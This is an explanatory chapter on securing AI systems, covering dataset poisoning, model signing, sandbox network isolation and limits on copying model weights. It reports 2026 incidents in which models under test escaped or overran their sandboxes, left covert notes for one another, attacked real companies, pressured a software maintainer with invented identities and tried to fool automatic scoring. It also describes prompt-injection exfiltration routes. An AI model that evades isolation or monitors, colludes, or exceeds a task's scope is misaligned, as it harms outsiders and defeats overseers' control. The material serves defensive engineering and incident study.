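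Many image datasets are lists of web addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain registration lapse, someone else can buy the domain and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough domains to corrupt a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. They recommend that the dataset's curator record a hash of each image, so that downloaders can hash the images they receive and discard any that do not match. Because the check is exact, it also rejects images that a site has harmlessly resized.

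A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that the original was safe. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, and many developers train on them. Someone can time malicious edits so that a snapshot captures them before other editors notice, and every copy of that snapshot would still have the correct hash. The guidance cites an estimate that as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia could be corrupted in this way. The agencies suggest capturing pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for review.

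Text collected directly from the web has no approved original to hash. The agencies suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organizations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. Few developers of large language models are likely to follow that advice, because much of their training text comes from the web.

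### Signed models

A published hash doesn't reveal tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature prevents this because forging one without the producer's private key is infeasible. The producer uses that key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The agencies recommend signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who changes it sign the new version.

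A model consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, describes how to sign them together:

1. The producer computes a hash of every file.
2. The producer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from a producer the user trusts.
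4. The software hashes the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, it rejects the model.

Signing only the weights would leave the settings and templates open to tampering, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and checking it again just before loading. If a laboratory signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training, and the signature would certify the altered version.

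Tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a free signing program in April 2025. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only for users who check the signature and know whose to expect, since an impostor can put a valid signature on their own model. Anyone who steals the producer's private key could also sign any model as the producer, which is why CoSAI favours certificates that expire quickly.

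A signature also does not show that a model behaves well. Sharif's draft standard for signing models and their training data cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. A model trained on those documents would pass every signature check. Producers can attach signed statements about a model's training data or test scores, but the signature only establishes who made the statement. A user who finds a statement false can stop trusting its producer.

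### Allowlists of programs

A program allowlist applies the same idea to the software on a computer. Before starting a program, the operating system hashes the program's file and blocks it if the hash is not on the list. This stops even malware that no security company has seen, whereas a list of forbidden programs stops only known malware. Anthropic includes such allowlisting among the more than 100 security controls that protect its model weights.

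The list takes constant work because every update changes a program's hash. A firm with 3,000 approved programs, each updated once a month, has to approve about 100 new hashes a day. It can save effort by approving everything a given publisher signs, but then it also admits that publisher's mistakes and anything a thief signs with the publisher's stolen key.

Hashing program files works less well for interpreters, which are programs that run instructions from other files. If the list approves the interpreter for Python, the language most AI researchers use, the interpreter will run any script it receives unless another control checks the scripts. An AI coding agent writes new scripts all day, and nobody can list their hashes in advance. The firm could remove the interpreter, which would make the agent useless for much of its work, or let the scripts run and restrict what they can access.

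## Restricting network connections

Without a network connection, a coding agent's unapproved scripts can't send a firm's files anywhere. Firms therefore run such agents in a sandbox, which separates running code from its host machine and other systems, and restrict the sandbox's network connections. Vendors call very different arrangements "isolated", and almost all of these arrangements still let some data in or out.

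### Degrees of isolation

The manufacturing firm could isolate its coding agent to six degrees, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Segmentation divides a network into parts and puts a firewall between them, which accepts or refuses connections by rule. It can keep the sandbox away from the payroll server. Whatever the rules permit still crosses, and internet access may remain open.
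- A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside the firm's own network, so requests to it don't travel over the internet. The requests and the data in them still reach the cloud provider.
- Under default refusal, the firewall blocks every outbound connection except those on a list. Traffic to the listed addresses still crosses, and so, often, do name lookups.
- An allowlisting proxy is a program that makes connections for the sandbox, but only to approved sites. Anything those sites accept can leave, and anything they serve can enter.
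- One-way transfer lets data travel in a single direction, for instance over an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Malicious files can still cross in that direction, and the sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived.
- An air gap is the absence of any network connection. People still carry updates in on drives and may carry data out the same way.

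The last two options suit few AI products. A laboratory that sells access to a model has to let questions in and answers out, so it can at most limit how much data leaves.

Firms often combine several kinds of network restriction. AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation for a sample system that runs coding agents, describes private endpoints for nine AWS services, a firewall that permits only encrypted web traffic to leave, and a list of approved domain names. The private endpoints alone would not stop an agent from connecting to other sites. An agent with no internet access can still do a lot of damage if it shares a network segment with a sensitive system, such as a payroll server. RAND recommends segmenting networks around sensitive infrastructure, and its controls for internal AI tools also restrict which internal services a model may reach.

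### Inbound and outbound rules

Inbound rules control who may start a connection to a machine, and outbound rules control where that machine may start one. Inbound rules would have protected the open Ollama servers from strangers, but they don't stop a malicious package, a dishonest employee or an agent that has read a planted instruction, because these are already inside. Firewalls also normally allow replies on any connection that an inside machine has started, so a sandbox that refuses every inbound connection can still fetch a web page with hidden instructions and send files out in response.

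In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a prompt that looked like routine work. One of its steps was to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Inbound rules could not have blocked the attack, because an employee supplied the prompt herself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on outbound connections and on the files Claude could read would have stopped it.

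Outbound rules also limit what agents can retrieve from the web. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, cites an audit of 731 agent runs conducted by Cursor, a maker of programming tools. In 57% of the cheating it identified, the agent had found the published fix on the web and copied it. One leading model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on a standard programming test. Another model judged the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain, but tests with open web access clearly measure agents' searching as well as their programming. Outbound rules also protect outsiders, since agents with unrestricted access can harm other people's systems, if only by the number of requests they send, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes.

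### One request for a package

Suppose the firm's agent writes a script to chart late steel deliveries and needs a plotting library from pypi.org, the main registry of Python packages. The request can meet four points of control:

1. At the name lookup, the sandbox asks a name server for the numeric address of pypi.org. The server receives only the name and can refuse to answer. It plays no part if a program connects straight to a numeric address.
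2. The firewall receives a numeric address and a port number, and can refuse either. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to a stranger look the same here, as encrypted connections to some address on port 443.
3. The proxy receives the name of the site and can refuse any that is not on its list. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can check the page requested and the data sent.
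4. The destination receives the whole request and can refuse it, for example because the account lacks permission. It can't tell whether the firm wanted the data to leave.

Since the firewall has so little information to work with, it is most useful for enforcing the simple rule that the sandbox may connect only to the proxy. Lists of numeric addresses are a poor substitute for names because outside services change their addresses, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains.

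The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox looks up the IP address itself after approving a hostname, and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. By default, it does not decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname supplied by the sandboxed program. Anthropic warns that a program could give an approved name and reach a different site. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a design for testing coding agents, narrows this gap by rejecting connections whose TLS handshake names a different host.

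The address returned for a name can also change between the check and the connection. *Sandlock* (2026) prevents this by looking up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeping that address for the whole run. However, a long run could lose its connection if the service changes address.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply much finer rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy whose rules cover the path and the type of request as well as the site, so a firm could let an agent download packages from a registry but not publish any. Programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificates in place of the real site's, and the team behind the Beam model had to install its own certificates in several places. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the sandbox.

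### Every path out

It helps to draw each system as a point and each permitted connection as an arrow. With an internal service that supplies packages, the drawing looks like this:

sandbox → package service → internet

A sandbox with no direct connection to the internet can still send data there through an internal system that has one. The sandbox is cut off from the internet only if no chain of allowed connections leads there. An administrator can't confirm this from the sandbox's own rules, which list only the harmless-looking internal connection, and has to check where the connections from that system lead as well.

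Suppose 200 sandboxes can reach a package service that an engineer fills by hand. If someone then lets the service fetch missing packages from the internet automatically, that one new connection gives all 200 sandboxes a path to the internet, even though nobody has edited any sandbox's rules.

A package service that works as designed passes on only requests for packages, but any flaw in it matters as much as a flaw in the firewall. In 2026, OpenAI's models breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face from a test environment. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the environment's network access consisted of an internal proxy and cache for packages.

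Administrators can also overlook the connection between a sandboxed agent and its model. The agent usually needs this connection, but the model's provider may offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's servers and whose traffic never passes through the firm's proxy. The design in *Who Grades the Agent?* therefore forwards only requests for the model's output by default. This also blocks file storage on the provider's shared account, where one test run could leave material for another.

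Commercial products have similar side paths. In Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, traffic to connected tools passes through Anthropic's servers, so the session's allowlist does not apply to it. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot coding agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not connected tool servers. An administrator who empties the allowlist in either product may wrongly believe that the agent is offline. To isolate the agent, the firm has to break a link in every path or put an enforcement point on it.

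### Name lookup left open

DNS lookups can leak data from a sandbox even when the firewall blocks every other connection. A query passes from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for the requested name, so whoever runs that server can read the query.

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents. According to BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells access-management software, AWS advertised the service's Sandbox mode as having no external access. BeyondTrust found that name lookups still left the sandbox and could carry data out, and reported this on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to correct the description instead. BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026, and AWS closed the route in April.

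AWS said that the service was operating as expected, because the sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon's file storage. That hardly explains why all lookups worked, since AWS sells a filter that answers only for approved names. AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode has "limited external network access". An automated AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any interpreter in that mode, as it does any with open internet access.

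The amount of data an attacker could have stolen depended on the sandbox's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every stored file in the customer's account.

OpenAI fixed a flaw of the same kind in ChatGPT's code sandbox on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

In the sample system, AWS estimates that filtering lookups costs less than $1 a month, out of $145–150 for the whole network layer. The filter can't stop connections to numeric addresses. A firewall that can stop them would cost about $274 a month for each endpoint, and the documentation describes the gap as acceptable for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated adversary. The filter also starts in a mode that only logs forbidden lookups, and if it fails, it lets all lookups through to avoid interrupting agents that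 may work for eight hours.

### Domains that many customers share

An allowlist entry gives an agent access to a whole service. If the firm approves the domain of the large cloud provider that stores its files, an agent can also reach storage that belongs to the provider's other customers. The sample system approves all of amazonaws.com, and AWS says its similarly broad entry for GitHub's hosted content could allow leaks. The ready-made list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, meant for downloading common software, includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. The list in *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security policies, has 205 entries, and few administrators could say what each one lets a program do.

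Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, since the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the documents through because the destination was on the list.

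Anthropic's remedy was a proxy that passes a request to the API only if the request carries the session's own token. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the entry permits everything the domain can do.

This remedy needs a separate proxy for each service, built by someone who understands that service. Anthropic has one for GitHub, which limits a cloud session's API requests to the repositories attached to it. A simpler measure, which OpenAI offers for its coding agent Codex, is to permit only the types of request that normally read data. This stops ordinary uploads, although even a request to read a page carries a little data in its URL.

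### Management interfaces and changeable settings

Cloud providers give each machine a local address where programs can fetch settings and temporary credentials. Traffic to it never reaches the internet, so rules about outside sites may not cover it. A program with those credentials might then open the firewall through the provider's management interface. The sandboxes in *Arctic-SWE* block this local address by default. So does Claude Code's proxy, though earlier versions connected to any address an approved domain name resolved to. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the agent no route to the interface that manages its Kubernetes cluster. Separate tool servers hold the necessary credentials and make changes for it.

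The other recurring mistake is keeping the restriction where the agent can edit it. Programs often get a proxy's address from a setting in their environment, and *Arctic-SWE* warns that a model can read that setting and remove it. If the network also refuses every connection that bypasses the proxy, a program that removes the setting loses its network access. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, and it also stops sandboxed commands from changing the files that hold its rules.

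Some of the remaining weaknesses are settings that administrators can turn off. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and the agent can request to retry a blocked command outside it.

A restriction can also fail because the software applies it incorrectly. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox software did not properly enforce network limits when the list of approved domains was empty. A user who chose this setting, the strictest one, could get no restriction at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November 2025. Before relying on such a setting, a firm should test that a forbidden connection fails.

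### Packages, patches and monitoring

Isolation is cheap to buy, and most of its cost comes from work that agents can no longer do. Coding agents constantly need packages, and the firm can supply them in several ways:

| Method | What the agent can get | Live path to the internet? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install first, then disconnect | What someone foresaw | No | The agent gets stuck if it needs anything else |
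| Mirror, copied in advance | Any package in the latest copy | No, if a separate system does the copying | Patches arrive late |
| Cache, filled on demand | Almost any public package | Yes, through the cache | A flaw in the cache exposes every sandbox |
| Case-by-case approval | Whatever the reviewer accepts | Yes, to approved sites | Reviewers stop paying attention |

OpenAI uses the first method for Codex. Setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent has none by default. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* can also switch to stricter network rules before the agent's first command. A malicious package could still do harm during setup, but no agent is reading untrusted instructions at that stage.

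If the firm copies a mirror every 30 days, a security patch arrives 15 days late on average. But the delay also means that a registry may discover and remove a malicious release before the firm copies it. The firm could therefore copy urgent patches at once and leave everything else for the next scheduled copy.

Laboratories that test agents have another reason to use dated copies. In some of the programming tasks in *Avalon-M1*, the public package service offered later versions of the project that the agent was supposed to repair. A copy made before the repair would not contain the answer. The network controls described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can direct package requests to selected snapshots. They also use caches, which log each sandbox's requests and reduce but do not eliminate outside traffic.

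Approval is the most flexible method and probably the least reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. When it added a sandbox that denied network access by default, these requests fell by 84%, so a firm boundary can also save users work. In a newer mode, a second model reviews each command together with the sites it needs, and those sites open for that command only. By Anthropic's figures, this reviewer blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate is tolerable when a fixed boundary is also in place, but much too high for the reviewer to replace the boundary. For most firms, a mirror with approval for the few remaining sites seems the best compromise.

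Web pages are harder to supply than packages because nobody can copy the whole web or list every useful site in advance. The firm could split the work between an agent that reads the web but has no confidential data and one that has the data but no network connection, so that neither could leak the data by itself.

Isolation can also prevent a firm's own security staff from monitoring an agent. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked why their monitoring software could not inspect the virtual machine where Cowork ran code. The boundary that contained the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

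Monitoring an isolated sandbox live requires another connection, and every connection is a possible way for data to leave. A one-way link lets logs out without letting commands in, but a compromised sandbox can write confidential data into its logs. A firm can keep that data inside by sending the logs to an internal server with no path to the internet. Many firms instead send them to a monitoring company that holds many customers' logs under one domain. The default allowlist for Anthropic's cloud sessions includes two such companies, Datadog and Honeycomb.

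## Isolation failures in AI testing in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked, or tried to attack, real people and companies during tests. All three were measuring how well the models could break into computers, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI had cut its sandboxes off from the internet, but the models got past the barrier. Anthropic mistakenly believed that a partner's sandboxes were offline. AISI had given its models internet access on purpose.

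### OpenAI's barrier

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, a sandbox that gave the model a command line, Python and other tools. Separate controls governed network connections, and engineers could set them differently for each kind of work. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages. The containers fetched packages from an internal service instead of public registries, and a second internal service could fetch web pages under central rules.

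Models under test could have done little useful work without services such as the shared package service, but each service was also a possible indirect path out of the isolated network. The models reached the internet through the package service and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Many containers also used the same credential for the package service, although the design was partly meant to make it easier to tell which run did what. From May onwards, models in training used this credential to leave notes for one another on the service, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, but the notes reappeared within days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluation organization METR, explains that the package service did not keep its users' activity separate. Separate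 credentials might have shown which run left a note, but they would not have stopped other runs from reading it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the intrusion:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the test continues |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails under heavy use, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it |
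| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |

The 27 June alert, two weeks before the intrusion, was triggered by a search for machines that accept connections. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose models were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The search may have seemed harmless because such searches are normal in a hacking test.

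In early July, engineers blocked the flaw and restarted the tests two days after discovering the damage. The models then found another flaw in the same service. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI first contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. It is also making broader changes:

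- Outbound connections may go only to approved destinations. High-risk runs may have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific work.
- High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster.
- Additional controls are meant to keep a compromised run or service from changing its own network rules.
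- OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the environment to look for weaknesses.
- Responders will get a tool that stops every run of a given test at once.

The cached service is a sensible exception, but it is another service shared between the sandbox and the internet, so it needs the closest attention.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The June alert came much earlier and did not help, so a new rule for responders may matter more than the new monitoring. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June somebody had to make the case for stopping.

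### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. All three incidents involved a test environment built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

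In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet without either company knowing.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. None of the models had to overcome a barrier to reach the internet.

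The earliest of the first three incidents found dates from April, but nobody noticed them for months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its review had missed, including a fourth incident from January. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe. This is reassuring, though the reviewing model belonged to the same family as the models under review.

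Anthropic names several causes. Nobody had checked every path to the internet before the tests began, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and neither company had reviewed the transcripts or network logs thoroughly enough. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

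Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that monitors runs in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the API keys must be stored outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this setup before every evaluation.

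Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the sandbox, but a claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

### Access granted on purpose

No boundary failed in the AISI case, though it looks similar from the victims' side. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 runs, models went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations.

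Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The models used a connection they were allowed to use, and AISI saw no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so a test of the sandbox's isolation would have found nothing wrong. But AISI had not limited what the models could do with the connection. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not seen a need for such instructions with models trained to behave well.

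AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged on 4 August, the day AISI published its report, that both AISI and Irregular had recently reported its models for going beyond the limits of tests.

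AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It already used simulated networks in all its other evaluations, and is now adding finer network controls to them, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. These limits may make a model appear less dangerous than it is, because it can't download tools or look things up.

### Faulty infrastructure or faulty models

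Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models could arguably be forgiven for treating real systems as part of the exercise, because it had told them they had no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped without being asked.

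Six weeks later, Anthropic largely withdrew this argument because the argument relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of output from the incident, without the context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

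Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. The research model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented the most damaging incident.

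OpenAI also accepts that its models misbehaved, but says the circumstances were rare: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other models that drew them away from their goal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that models discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Training also contributed, because in some training tasks models had earned rewards by using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and such behaviour became more common as training went on.

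In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products cut the rate of such attacks by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the test set-up, which lacked them, made the behaviour much worse. The result is less reassuring about isolation barriers, because laboratories will keep testing models without these safeguards to find out what the models can do.

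METR gives more weight to the models' choices in its investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some joined after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes the models as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

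The METR team had to rely on AI agents that it considers often unreliable for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies was outside the investigation's scope. The report is therefore good evidence that the models misbehaved, but it can't show how much difference better barriers would have made.

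AISI examined the models' behaviour separately from its own security failings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the AISI test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

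Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training may explain such improvements, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test.

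This disagreement makes little difference to whoever builds the sandbox. If a model causes harm in 30% of runs in an environment left open by mistake, the chance of at least one harmful run in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

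The relative importance of weak isolation and model behaviour differs from case to case. At Anthropic, a working barrier would have been enough, because nothing blocked the models' access. OpenAI had a barrier, but its models kept trying until they got through, so their persistence was part of the cause. At AISI, the models' judgement was almost the only protection for outsiders, apart from the outsiders' own caution.

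### What to check before a run

Each of these failures suggests a check that someone could have carried out beforehand:

| What must be true | How to check it | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden connections fail | Try several from inside the sandbox, to an outside address that the tester controls | Anthropic |
| No shared service leads out | Assume that each service is compromised, and try to reach the internet from it | OpenAI |
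| Runs can't communicate | Leave a harmless marker in one run and look for it from another | OpenAI |
| The task has a permitted solution | Complete it once within the rules | OpenAI, AISI |
| The model knows the limits | Compare the prompt with the real environment, and check that fictional names don't belong to real companies | Anthropic, AISI |
| An alert stops the run | Break a rule harmlessly and time how long the run continues | All three |

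The connection test has to run inside the actual sandbox. A configuration file or a partner's assurance shows only the intended setup, which was correct in Anthropic's case even though isolation failed. The test also has to be repeated because a later change can open a new path, and Anthropic now requires it before every evaluation. OpenAI rebuilt its package service and resumed testing within two days, which left little time to look for other flaws.

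If a test needs internet access, the tester has to check the limits on that access. For example, if models may download tools but not post anything, the tester should confirm that an attempt to post from the sandbox fails. For its unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether those evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

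These checks are better at finding mistakes than unknown flaws. To look for those flaws, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision. The sandbox should have no internet access during this test and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox, since the attempt may succeed.

Even if 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, or 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments. Together, those agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a test with a single model would have underestimated what they could do. A second, independent barrier is therefore necessary even when the first has passed every check.

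The alert test should cover monitoring that does not depend on the model's own account of events. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after a run would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they would have accepted its written claims that its targets were not real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. At OpenAI and AISI, the alerts that finally led staff to stop the tests came from ordinary security tools that monitored account activity and network traffic.

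## Limiting how much data can leave, to protect model weights

A laboratory that sells access to a model can't isolate it completely, but it can limit how much data leaves its servers. Thieves who had broken in would then need a long time to copy the weights out, which would give the laboratory a better chance of catching them before they finished.

### Why a volume limit suits weights

Weights are large, and a thief needs nearly all of them. Someone who steals a tenth of a customer list can use that tenth, but a tenth of a model's weights is close to worthless, because every answer depends on calculations that run through all the model's layers. If the weights take up W bits and at most C bits can leave each second, copying them takes at least

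W / C seconds.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take 93 days. If security staff noticed the theft after a week, the thief would have at most 76 gigabytes, less than 8% of the model.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. If each of 1,000 servers is allowed to send 1 megabit per second, together they can send out the whole model in 2.2 hours. Staff also need to track totals over months, since a thief who pauses keeps the data already taken.

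A thief could cut the 93 days to 46 by first compressing each weight from eight bits to four, which usually reduces a model's quality only slightly. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model is much less protected, because the thief can download the original and needs to steal only the company's changes. If those changes are an adapter with 0.8% as many weights as the model, as in the earlier LoRA example, the theft takes about 18 hours at 1 megabit per second.

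### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Most of its other new controls followed established practice, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this one as more experimental. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until even attackers who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights undetected. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

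Anthropic has not published its limits on outgoing data, so outsiders can't work out how long it would take to steal the weights. To set a limit, engineers had to find out which data was leaving and why, and Anthropic says this soon improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Under Anthropic's two-party rule, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key and write a justification, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically.

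In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including these two. Suppose a thief has an engineer's password. Several of the controls stand between that password and a complete copy of the weights:

1. Logging in also takes the engineer's hardware key.
2. The login works only from a device that Anthropic manages and has approved.
3. The systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.
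4. Privileged cloud sessions require a new login every hour.
5. A second employee has to approve access to the weights.
6. Cloud storage rules block anyone from writing the weights to a location outside Anthropic's control.
7. The bandwidth limit slows down any copy that leaves over the network.

This arrangement is sensible because most of the steps fail in different ways. But they are not fully independent, since someone who took over the system that manages cloud permissions might be able to change several at once.

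Anthropic has also planned to use fake weights as bait. The October 2024 entry in its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as a precise way to detect intruders. Staff have no reason to open a fake file, so almost any access to it deserves investigation.

The company's second risk report, from August 2026, lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without saying which six. The redaction is reasonable because publishing the caveats would help thieves, but it leaves the public with little evidence about whether the bandwidth limit works as described or has large exceptions.

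### RAND's five security levels

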